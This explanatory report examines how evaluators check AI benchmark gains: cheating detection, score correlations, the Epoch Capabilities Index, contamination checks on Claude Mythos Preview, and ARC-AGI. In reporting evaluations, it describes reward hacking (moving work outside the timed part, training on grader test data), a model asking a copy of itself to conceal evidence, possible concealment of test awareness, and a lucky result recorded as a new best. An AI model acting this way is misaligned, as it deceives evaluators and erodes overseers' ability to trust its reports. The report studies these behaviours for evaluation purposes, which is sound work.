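A real decline in cheating is quite possible. Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found a clear link between capability and cheating, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal. If so, developers can train models to cheat less even as they become more capable.

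The difficulty is that evaluators see only the cheating they catch:

detected rate = true rate × share of cheating that evaluators catch

If the detected rate of cheating falls from 20% to 4%, cheating may have become a fifth as common, or evaluators may be catching a fifth as large a share of it. AISI estimates how much cheating its automated monitor misses by testing it on examples that people have found, so the estimate leaves out cheating that people also miss.

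METR raised this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, but warned that it might worry more about a later model with much less visible misbehaviour, which could have learned to evade detection. In one incident OpenAI had shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Transformer adds that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor. The model may have noticed the tests less often, or noticed them without saying so. The difference matters because models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, as OpenAI acknowledges.

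Some tests measure cheating without the need to judge a transcript. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. Kouremetis and colleagues describe a related benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose tasks cannot be solved within the rules, so every pass involves cheating. A low cheating rate on either benchmark is good evidence that the model avoided those particular loopholes during the test. It is weaker evidence about loopholes nobody planted, or about a model that recognises the trap.

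As with a suspected shortcut, evaluators could also close a loophole and rerun the tasks. A drop in the score would suggest that the model had been using the loophole, even if no reviewer had noticed. This works best when closing the loophole doesn't also remove something needed to solve the tasks legitimately, as blocking web access would.

None of this shows how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. OpenAI tries to find out by having the new model respond in real conversations that users had with an earlier one. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. METR argues that ruling out the possibility that a model has become better at concealment would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't normally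 get before a release.

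## Do gains on many benchmarks show one general capability?

A leaked answer key or a loophole in one benchmark should raise a model's score on that benchmark but barely change its other scores. Evaluators therefore check whether the model has improved on many tests. Scores on most benchmarks usually rise together, but researchers disagree about whether this reflects one underlying ability or many separate skills that developers train at the same time.

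### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI measured the agreement between benchmarks with rank correlation, which compares the order in which two tests place the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across 17 benchmarks, the median for a pair was 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different categories 0.68. (Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the number of benchmarks as 15.)

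Data spread over many years inflate these correlations, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. For n models, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose three old models and three new ones take two tests. Both tests rank every new model above every old one, but they rank the models within each generation in opposite orders. Counting up from the lowest score, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 on the first test and 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4 on the second. The squared differences add up to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. That would suggest fairly good agreement between the tests, but the correlation within each generation is −1.

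Principal component analysis gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores. The weights are set so that this total, called the first component, captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so no single benchmark dominated.

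The share depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If K benchmarks count equally and every pair has the same correlation r, then

first component's share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

A single factor would explain 20% of the variance across five unrelated benchmarks and 76% across five that correlate with each other at 0.7. Other datasets have produced larger shares than Epoch's. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Such figures are hard to compare because they depend on which models and tests the researchers include and how they handle missing scores.

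Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of time. They estimated how each benchmark's scores rise with release date, then analysed only how far each model was above or below that trend. Kearns did the same with model size instead of release date.

| Study | Data | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
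| Kearns | 19 reasoning tasks | Model size | Mean rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of the variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | First factor's share of the common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The pattern is weaker among models of the same age or size, but those that do well on one test still tend to do well on others. The adjustment may also overcorrect, because newer models really are better and subtracting the trend removes that progress too. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Zhu's drop of 14.9 points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so chance could explain all of it.

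### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because scores move together so closely, Epoch AI combines them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability:

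expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve of score against capability is S-shaped, flattening towards 0% for much weaker models and 100% for much stronger ones.

The formula resembles those of item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as a single question because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

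A program estimates C, D and α by adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. The original dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had been run on every benchmark, so the method relies on overlaps. If model A was run on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on benchmarks 2 and 3, then benchmark 2 connects them. A chain of such overlaps can place a model that was run only on easy old benchmarks on the same scale as one that was run only on hard new ones.

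Only differences between C and D matter, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and rates a model only if it has scores on at least four benchmarks. The index now uses 41 benchmarks. In the original study, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, or roughly 15 points a year on the current scale.

### Checking one surprising score

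The formula lets an evaluator check whether a surprising score fits the rest of a model's results. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and other tests put a new model at 155. These numbers are illustrative. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%, but the model scores 85%. The gap of 23 points is called the residual. Rearranging the formula gives the capability that would match the observed score:

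C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

For a score of 85%, this is 150 + 1.73 / 0.1, or about 167. On this benchmark, the model performs like one that is 12 points more capable, which is most of a year's progress at the rate above. Unless other tests also give about 167, the jump looks specific to this benchmark.

Some residuals are noise. The typical error (the root mean square) in the fit by Ho and colleagues was about 10 percentage points, so a residual of 23 points is unusual. But among more than a thousand scores, a few that large will occur by chance.

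The evaluator should leave the suspect benchmark out when estimating the model's capability, because including it makes its score look less unusual. Suppose the model has four equally weighted scores, and the suspect one implies a capability of 167 while the other three imply 155. Using all four gives an estimate of 158, which raises the expected score on the suspect benchmark to 69% and shrinks the residual to 16 points.

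The check is also weak when scores are close to 100%. With a slope of 0.1, scores of 95% and 98% correspond to capabilities more than 9 points apart, but a few wrong reference answers could account for the difference in scores.

A large residual shows that a gain is narrow, but the gain may still be real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for programming, and Google for tasks involving images. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model's other mathematics scores also correspond to 167, the model has probably improved at mathematics in general, not just on one test.

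### Detecting an acceleration

A long series of index values can also show whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines to the index values of models that were the most capable when released. The lines meet at a breakpoint that the program chooses. They count it as an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and this false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 20% probability of acceleration to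 about 40%. They therefore recommend using the method to flag cases that need further investigation.

In the real data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the threshold. Reasoning models, which began to appear a few months later, probably explain much of the faster progress. Anthropic has since used the index to track its own models.

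### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one number captures so much of a model's performance across benchmarks. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and each needs its own training, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

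The history of language models supports the deep explanation. Models trained to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another, even though nobody designed them for those tasks. Scores on benchmarks from different fields also correlate almost as strongly as scores on benchmarks from the same field. If each skill needed its own training, developers with different priorities should produce models with very different strengths, and mathematics scores should predict programming scores less well than they do.

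The contingent explanation can account for much of this too. The richest developers can afford the best data and the most training in every skill, so scores would rise and fall together even if training in one skill did nothing for the others. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if one ability were enough. AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human players at Go, could do nothing else. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same training on a type of task, most of the newer models' lead disappeared.

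Epoch AI found a second component in its data that gives some support to the contingent explanation. Models that rank high on it are good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and agentic work. It had not invested similarly in mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at it.

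This is weak evidence, as Epoch acknowledges. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, and a strong general ability is compatible with some specialisation. The two explanations could also both be true, since training in one skill probably helps with some others but not all.

Psychologists have argued over a similar question about human intelligence for more than a century. Krakauer notes that the first component of human test scores typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. Some psychologists attribute this component to a single mental capacity, while others think that different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small processes. Correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right, for people or for models.

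The explanations differ most in what they predict for tasks that nobody has trained a model to do. In a deep world, a model that gains 10 points on the index should also improve at those tasks, while in a contingent world it might not. Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark, but points out that outsiders do not know what is unusual for a model because they have not seen its training data.

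### How many abilities do the scores reveal?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model predicted most scores well. When they hid half of a model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from data on earlier models and five of each new model's scores, with a median error of 4.8 points.

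An evaluator could use such predictions as a second check on a suspicious score. If a model scores 85% on a benchmark where five of its other scores predict 62%, the benchmark deserves a closer look. But some prediction errors are much larger than the median, so the gap may only reflect a poor prediction.

The first number tracks general capability. The second separates benchmarks of programming and long documents from those of web research and competition mathematics, and four of the five models that score highest on it are versions of Claude. "Claudiness" therefore seems to appear in this dataset too, though different skills define it here. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the second number may also partly reflect how much a model has trained for the type of task.

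Zhu cites two other studies that found more abilities, one identifying three factors in 27 tasks and the other eight in 44 benchmarks. The count depends on the method as well as the data. When Kearns assumed that scores rise with ability in a straight line, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns assumed an S-curve instead, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding model size to the S-curve model barely changed these shares. One ability therefore appeared dominant partly because the first analysis assumed a straight line.

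Zhu also tested whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something that academic benchmarks miss. Under a rule fixed in advance, the four work-like benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then hid each of them in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' small advantage isn't specific to work, because it also appeared for the academic benchmarks. It reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. A single number apparently captures most, but not quite all, of the information in these scores.

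The general factor may be getting weaker. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. But the 64% comes from only four models. Some of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated by then. When most models score near the ceiling, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks.

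Krakauer also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialisation, but arithmetic explains the average. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average score. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on another. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

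A single scale fits the scores less well when human test-takers are included. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Researchers have therefore extended the index to four axes, which they call fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Four axes predict held-out scores better than one does. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases tend to improve on their predecessors. The legacy axis consists mainly of old benchmarks that nobody has run on the latest models, so it may reflect the age of the tests more than a separate ability.

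The *ADELE technical blog* goes further and argues that one to three abilities cannot explain the "jagged" performance of language models, which do very well on some tasks and badly on others. But a general factor that accounts for half of the variance leaves the other half for such unevenness. The blog's stronger objection is that most of these analyses cover a moderate number of benchmarks, often in mathematics and reasoning, so a factor found there may not extend to the rest of what people do.

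### Does capability have a natural scale?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the data can show which of two models is more capable, but not by how much. The distances on the scale come from the assumed curve. If that curve has a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two.

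A different curve would give different distances. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well. A rise from 88% to 98% counts for almost twice as much as a rise from 27% to 50% on the S-curve, but less than half as much on the straight line.

The choice of benchmarks can also distort the trend. The acceleration of 2024 coincided with the arrival of many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The new tests may therefore have made the scale favour the new models' strengths. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, but METR also combined an easier set of tasks with a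 harder one, so the two measures may share the same distortion. The essay calls this explanation far from conclusive, and a real acceleration remains quite plausible.

The objection is much less damaging to the models' ranking, and an evaluator can check a suspicious score using the ranking alone. Suppose several older models also scored about 85% on the suspect benchmark. If they beat the new model on most other tests, its 85% is too high for its general ability, whatever scale is used. If no older model has scored as high, this comparison is impossible, and the evaluator has to rely on the assumed curve.

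### What breadth can rule out

Gains on many benchmarks are strong evidence that a leak in just one of them isn't the whole explanation. If each of eight benchmarks had a 20% chance of a leak large enough to explain a jump, and the leaks were independent, the chance that all eight had one would be less than three in a million.

But inflated scores often have a common cause. One web crawl can collect many benchmarks, and a developer can decide to train for every well-known test. If there is a 20% chance that the developer trained for all eight benchmarks, the probability that all eight scores are inflated is at least 20%. Leaks can also affect several benchmarks at once, as they did for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base.

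Counting benchmarks can also overstate how broad a gain is. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the six benchmarks on one leaderboard provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so a gain on both is little more informative than a gain on one.

Training for many tests at once raises the whole index without leaving large residuals, because a residual appears only when one score is inconsistent with the rest. Ho and colleagues looked for this inflation by comparing nine benchmarks for which leading developers publish scores with ten for which they don't. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Gaps of this size were fairly common when the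 researchers divided the benchmarks at random (average p-value 0.22).

This is some evidence against very large inflation on average, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. An average over all models can also hide a few that developers optimised heavily for benchmarks. Epoch AI mentions signs that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others.

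An evaluator can make the same comparison for a single new model by calculating its index twice, once from the well-known benchmarks and once from tests its developer is unlikely to have trained for. If the model's lead over its predecessor is about as large on the second set, training for the well-known benchmarks explains little of the gain. If the lead mostly disappears, the model may still have learned many useful skills, but its higher index is weak evidence of improvement on tasks outside those benchmarks.

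## How was the leap of Claude Mythos Preview checked?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored far above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. Anthropic published its checks on these scores in some detail, and outside analysts have since examined the jump using their own data.

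| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gain (points) | Better of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 | 95.2% |
| CharXiv (scientific charts), no tools | 61.5% | 86.1% | 24.6 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 57.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 16.8 | 44.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 80.6% |
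| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 6.9 | 75.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 | 94.3% |

A large gain over Opus 4.6 was not always a large gain over the best existing model. On USAMO, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was only 2.4 points behind Mythos Preview.

### Tasks the model could not have seen

USAMO is the national mathematics olympiad for American school students. The 2026 exam took place on 21 and 22 March, after Mythos Preview's training cut-off, so leaked questions cannot explain its 97.6% score. The grading is less certain, because the answers are proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each proof, three models graded it, and Anthropic counted the lowest grade. Two of the judges were Claude models, including Mythos Preview, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. MathArena, whose grading method Anthropic followed, had measured 47.0% for Opus 4.6,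 compared with Anthropic's 42.3%. That difference of about 5 points is small next to the 55-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

The gain in writing olympiad proofs was therefore almost certainly real. How far it extends to other tasks is less clear, because the exam has only six problems, all of a type that a developer can train for heavily.

Two unpublished tasks give some evidence about the leap. In one, the model had to predict and design the function of RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Its average result was in the top quarter of the human participants, but was only a moderate improvement on Opus 4.6. In the other, outside testers gave an early version an unpublished machine learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement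 those four. They also said the task was unusually easy to verify, so it probably suits a model better than most research does.

### Removing suspect tasks from SWE-bench

Anthropic saw signs of memorisation in all three versions of SWE-bench that it checked (Verified, Pro and Multilingual). In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own fix, then seemed to recall the original fix.

Anthropic had a Claude model compare every submitted fix with the original fix and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely it was to have been memorised. A simple program also looked for copied comments. If any compared model's attempt at a task looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that task for all of them. Anthropic repeated this at every possible cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.7, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. That would still leave a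 lead of at least 9.6 points on Verified and 20.9 on Pro.

This check is only as reliable as the detector. Suppose the old model can solve 404 of 500 tasks, and the new model can solve the same 404 without memorisation and has memorised 65 others. The detector flags 60 tasks, but only 20 of them are memorised, and both models can solve the other 40. On the remaining 440 tasks, the new model solves 409 and the old one 364. The new model's lead falls from 13 points to about 10, even though all of it comes from memorisation. These numbers are invented, but the fall is about as large as the one Anthropic found. Trying many cut-offs helps only if the detector gives higher scores to tasks the model has memorised.

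Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the suspect tasks. As Anthropic put the suspect tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same, so these tasks were evidently harder for the older models.

The flaws in SWE-bench Verified are a further reason for doubt. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published in May 2026, points out that Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% is well above the 83.6% ceiling implied by the 82 tasks in which OpenAI found serious flaws. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 52 of those 82. Opus 4.6 failed 96 tasks, which could include all 82 flawed ones. At worst, then, about 52 of the 66 tasks Mythos Preview gained were flawed. It may have inferred some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but memorisation is a likely explanation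 for at least part of this gain.

SWE-bench Pro is better evidence, although it has problems too. The same analysis measured the curves in Anthropic's chart and found a higher median estimate of memorisation for Pro (42%) than for Verified (35%), even though OpenAI had found far fewer leaks in Pro. Either Pro had leaked more by the time Anthropic trained the model, or the estimates are unreliable. The chart also implies that Mythos Preview scored 84.8% on Pro, but Anthropic's table gives 77.8%, and the analysis found no explanation for the difference.

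Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the SWE-bench gains, partly because it saw similar gains on private benchmarks that aren't in any training data. This is probably its best argument, but outsiders can't check it.

### Charts, exam questions and web searches

Anthropic searched the training data for questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, and found most of them together with their answers. It then rewrote 100 questions so that the correct answer changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, whereas a model that relied on memorised answers should have scored lower.

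With 100 items, the margin of error on a score of about 85% is 7 points, so this check could miss a small inflation. It would probably have caught one large enough to explain the whole 24.6-point gain over Opus 4.6. But part of that gain may come from a change in grading. Anthropic had started showing the grader the model's reasoning as well as its answer, which made almost no difference to most scores but noticeably lowered the CharXiv score of Opus 4.6. Rewriting the questions cannot reveal this effect.

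Anthropic did not report a score on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, because it could not measure the contamination. Many of the images were in the training data, and few of the questions could be rewritten at the same difficulty, so a test of only those few would have been unrepresentative. Omitting the score was reasonable, but without it nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the model also made a leap on this benchmark.

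Anthropic tested the model on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, with no tools and no separate thinking. It got 24.0% right. Some longer answers contained deduction, so Anthropic regards the 15.1% it measured on short answers as a better upper limit on memorisation.

The formula for remembered answers gives an idea of what this could do to the full score of 86.9%. If the model remembers 15.1% of the answers, regardless of difficulty, it would have scored 84.6% without them:

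0.846 + 0.151 × (1 − 0.846) = 0.869

The leaks would then account for 2.3 points of the 3.2-point gain over Opus 4.6, which scored 83.7%. They would explain less of the gain if memorized answers also raised Opus 4.6's score, but Anthropic doesn't give an equivalent figure for that model. The clearer improvement on this benchmark is in efficiency, since Mythos Preview used about 226,000 tokens per question, compared with about 1.11 million for Opus 4.6.

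### Two new ways of cheating

Anthropic also gives its models AI research tasks, such as making a training program run faster. It found two kinds of cheating that it had not seen on these tasks before. In one, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In the other, the model found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the runs in which it found such problems, and people checked every run that set a top score. These checks protect the published records quite well against cheating that a reviewer would recognise, but less well against cheating that looks like ordinary work.

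A fault in the same tests had the opposite effect on the measured gain. In June, Anthropic found that runs of the training task had used different types of processor, which affected the timing. It repeated the runs on a single type.

| Average speed-up | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April system card | 34× | 51.9× | 1.5 |
| Repeated on one type of processor | 30.8× | 60.8× | 2.0 |

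### Did the trend bend?

To check whether the model was ahead of the earlier trend, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. The AECI uses Epoch AI's method, but most of its several hundred benchmarks are internal, so its scores can't be compared with the public ones. Like Ho and colleagues, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models Anthropic used as the breakpoint.

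The range is so wide partly because very few models determine the second slope. With the latest possible breakpoint, the result depends heavily on the announcement date. Suppose a company's best models improve by 15 points a year, and the next one arrives after two months with a gain of 8 points. That is a rate of 48 points a year, or 3.2 times the old one. If the company had announced the same model after six months, the rate would have been 16 points a year and the ratio about 1.1.

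Mythos Preview's own position on the scale is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks are too easy to place it precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. When it removed groups of benchmarks and models, the bend remained, but its size varied considerably. These results are decent evidence that Anthropic's models improved faster than before, but poor evidence of how much faster. The frequent false alarms in Ho and colleagues' simulations are a reason for some doubt even about whether improvement sped up.

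### Did AI cause the bend?

A bend in the trend would be more alarming if AI had caused it, because better models could then speed up the development of still better ones. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking the bend doesn't reflect such a doubling.

Anthropic's most direct check was to trace the gains to particular research advances and interview the people involved. It says they made those advances without significant help from AI. If accurate, this settles most of the question. But Anthropic keeps the advances secret, so the public can't verify its account, though some external reviewers received more detail.

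Its second reason is that the slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed. This is true, and it rules out Mythos Preview as the cause of the bend, but earlier AI models could still have caused it. It also leaves open what Mythos Preview will contribute to the development of its successors.

The third reason rests on a staff survey. Employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, with wide variation. Anthropic argues that progress also depends on computing power, so this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two. It estimates that a doubling would take about ten times as much uplift. One simple way to write the relationship is

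speed-up in progress = (speed-up in staff productivity)^e

where e measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. If a 40-fold gain in productivity is needed for a doubling, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. If e were 0.5, a fourfold gain would be enough for a doubling. The conclusion therefore depends on an estimate of e that Anthropic has not explained in public, and on employees' ability to judge their own productivity. Still, the survey concerned Mythos Preview itself. The weaker models that helped to build it presumably gave less of a boost, which makes the argument stronger for the bend than for what came afterwards.

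Finally, Anthropic checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic concedes that this evidence is selective, because the company did not look for contributions that people had underrated.

These reasons make it likely that people, rather than AI, mainly caused the bend. Anthropic's wider claim, that the model was nowhere near replacing its researchers, rests mainly on daily use. One of 18 employees surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. In one session, it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

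### Ahead of Anthropic's trend, or everyone's?

Anthropic's chart contains only its own models. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of that chart's trend. It then uses the published scores to place the model on Epoch AI's public scale, alongside other companies' models. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about one month ahead, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other benchmarks raised the estimate to two months.

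Both results can be right, because Anthropic had been behind on some skills, such as mathematical proofs, and partly caught up with its competitors. The gain was therefore large for the company but small for the field. The one-to-two-month lead also depends on which dates are used, because the analysis dates other models from their general release and Mythos Preview from its announcement. But on the analysis's trend line for individual benchmarks, Mythos Preview is about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, so the gain was not equally small on every benchmark.

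The two outside assessments disagree most about cybersecurity. *How good is Mythos?* put the model less than a month ahead of trend and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

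Much of the disagreement comes from the version tested and the choice of benchmarks. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. The May analysis also relied heavily on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview was only 1.3 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, and newer, harder tests showed a much larger gap. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore better for the April version, though it mostly concerns exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack.

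Anthropic had tested that skill on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic removed both and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across the tests, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview still led the newer Claude Opus 4.8, producing a full exploit in 70.8% of attempts compared with 8.8%.

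It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at *finding* weaknesses. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 average. But many of them had just received the model and a large budget for using it, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

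### What later models showed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) that the company admitted Opus 4.7 was the weaker model. Its AECI score was almost exactly back on the old trend line. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of its system card, takes this as support for the view that Mythos Preview led because it was larger, and adds that Anthropic had probably waited longer before evaluating Mythos Preview.

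| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 154.1 | On the old trend |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 155.5 | On the old trend |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | Above it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | Above it by a similar amount |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | Above it |

(Anthropic recalculates the index with each release, and the first two figures come from a smaller set of 11 tests, on which Mythos Preview scored 158.3.)

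Mythos 5 was the first real test of whether the faster pace would continue. Two months after Mythos Preview, a model would score about 161.4 at the old rate of about 15 points a year, 163.6 at 1.86 times that rate, and 169.7 at 4.3 times. Anthropic measured 161.3, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4. This closely fits the old rate and is hard to reconcile with the 4.3-times estimate, but it cannot rule out the 1.86-times estimate. Anthropic reads the result as a one-off jump that raised the trend line without making it steeper. METR, which tested Mythos 5 before its release, also found it consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but METR's tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

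Opus 5 then became the first Opus model above the old line. Anthropic does not see this as a further change in slope, but calls the evidence inconclusive. The advances behind Mythos Preview may have reached Anthropic's cheaper Opus models. Model size alone now seems a less convincing explanation for the original jump, because Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the index and, according to the review *Claude Opus 5*, costs half as much and runs somewhat faster.

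## Do benchmark gains carry over to new tests and real work?

Most of the checks on Claude Mythos Preview compared benchmark scores with other benchmark scores. A broad gain should also appear on later tests that measure the same ability in a new form, and in work that companies normally pay people to do.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

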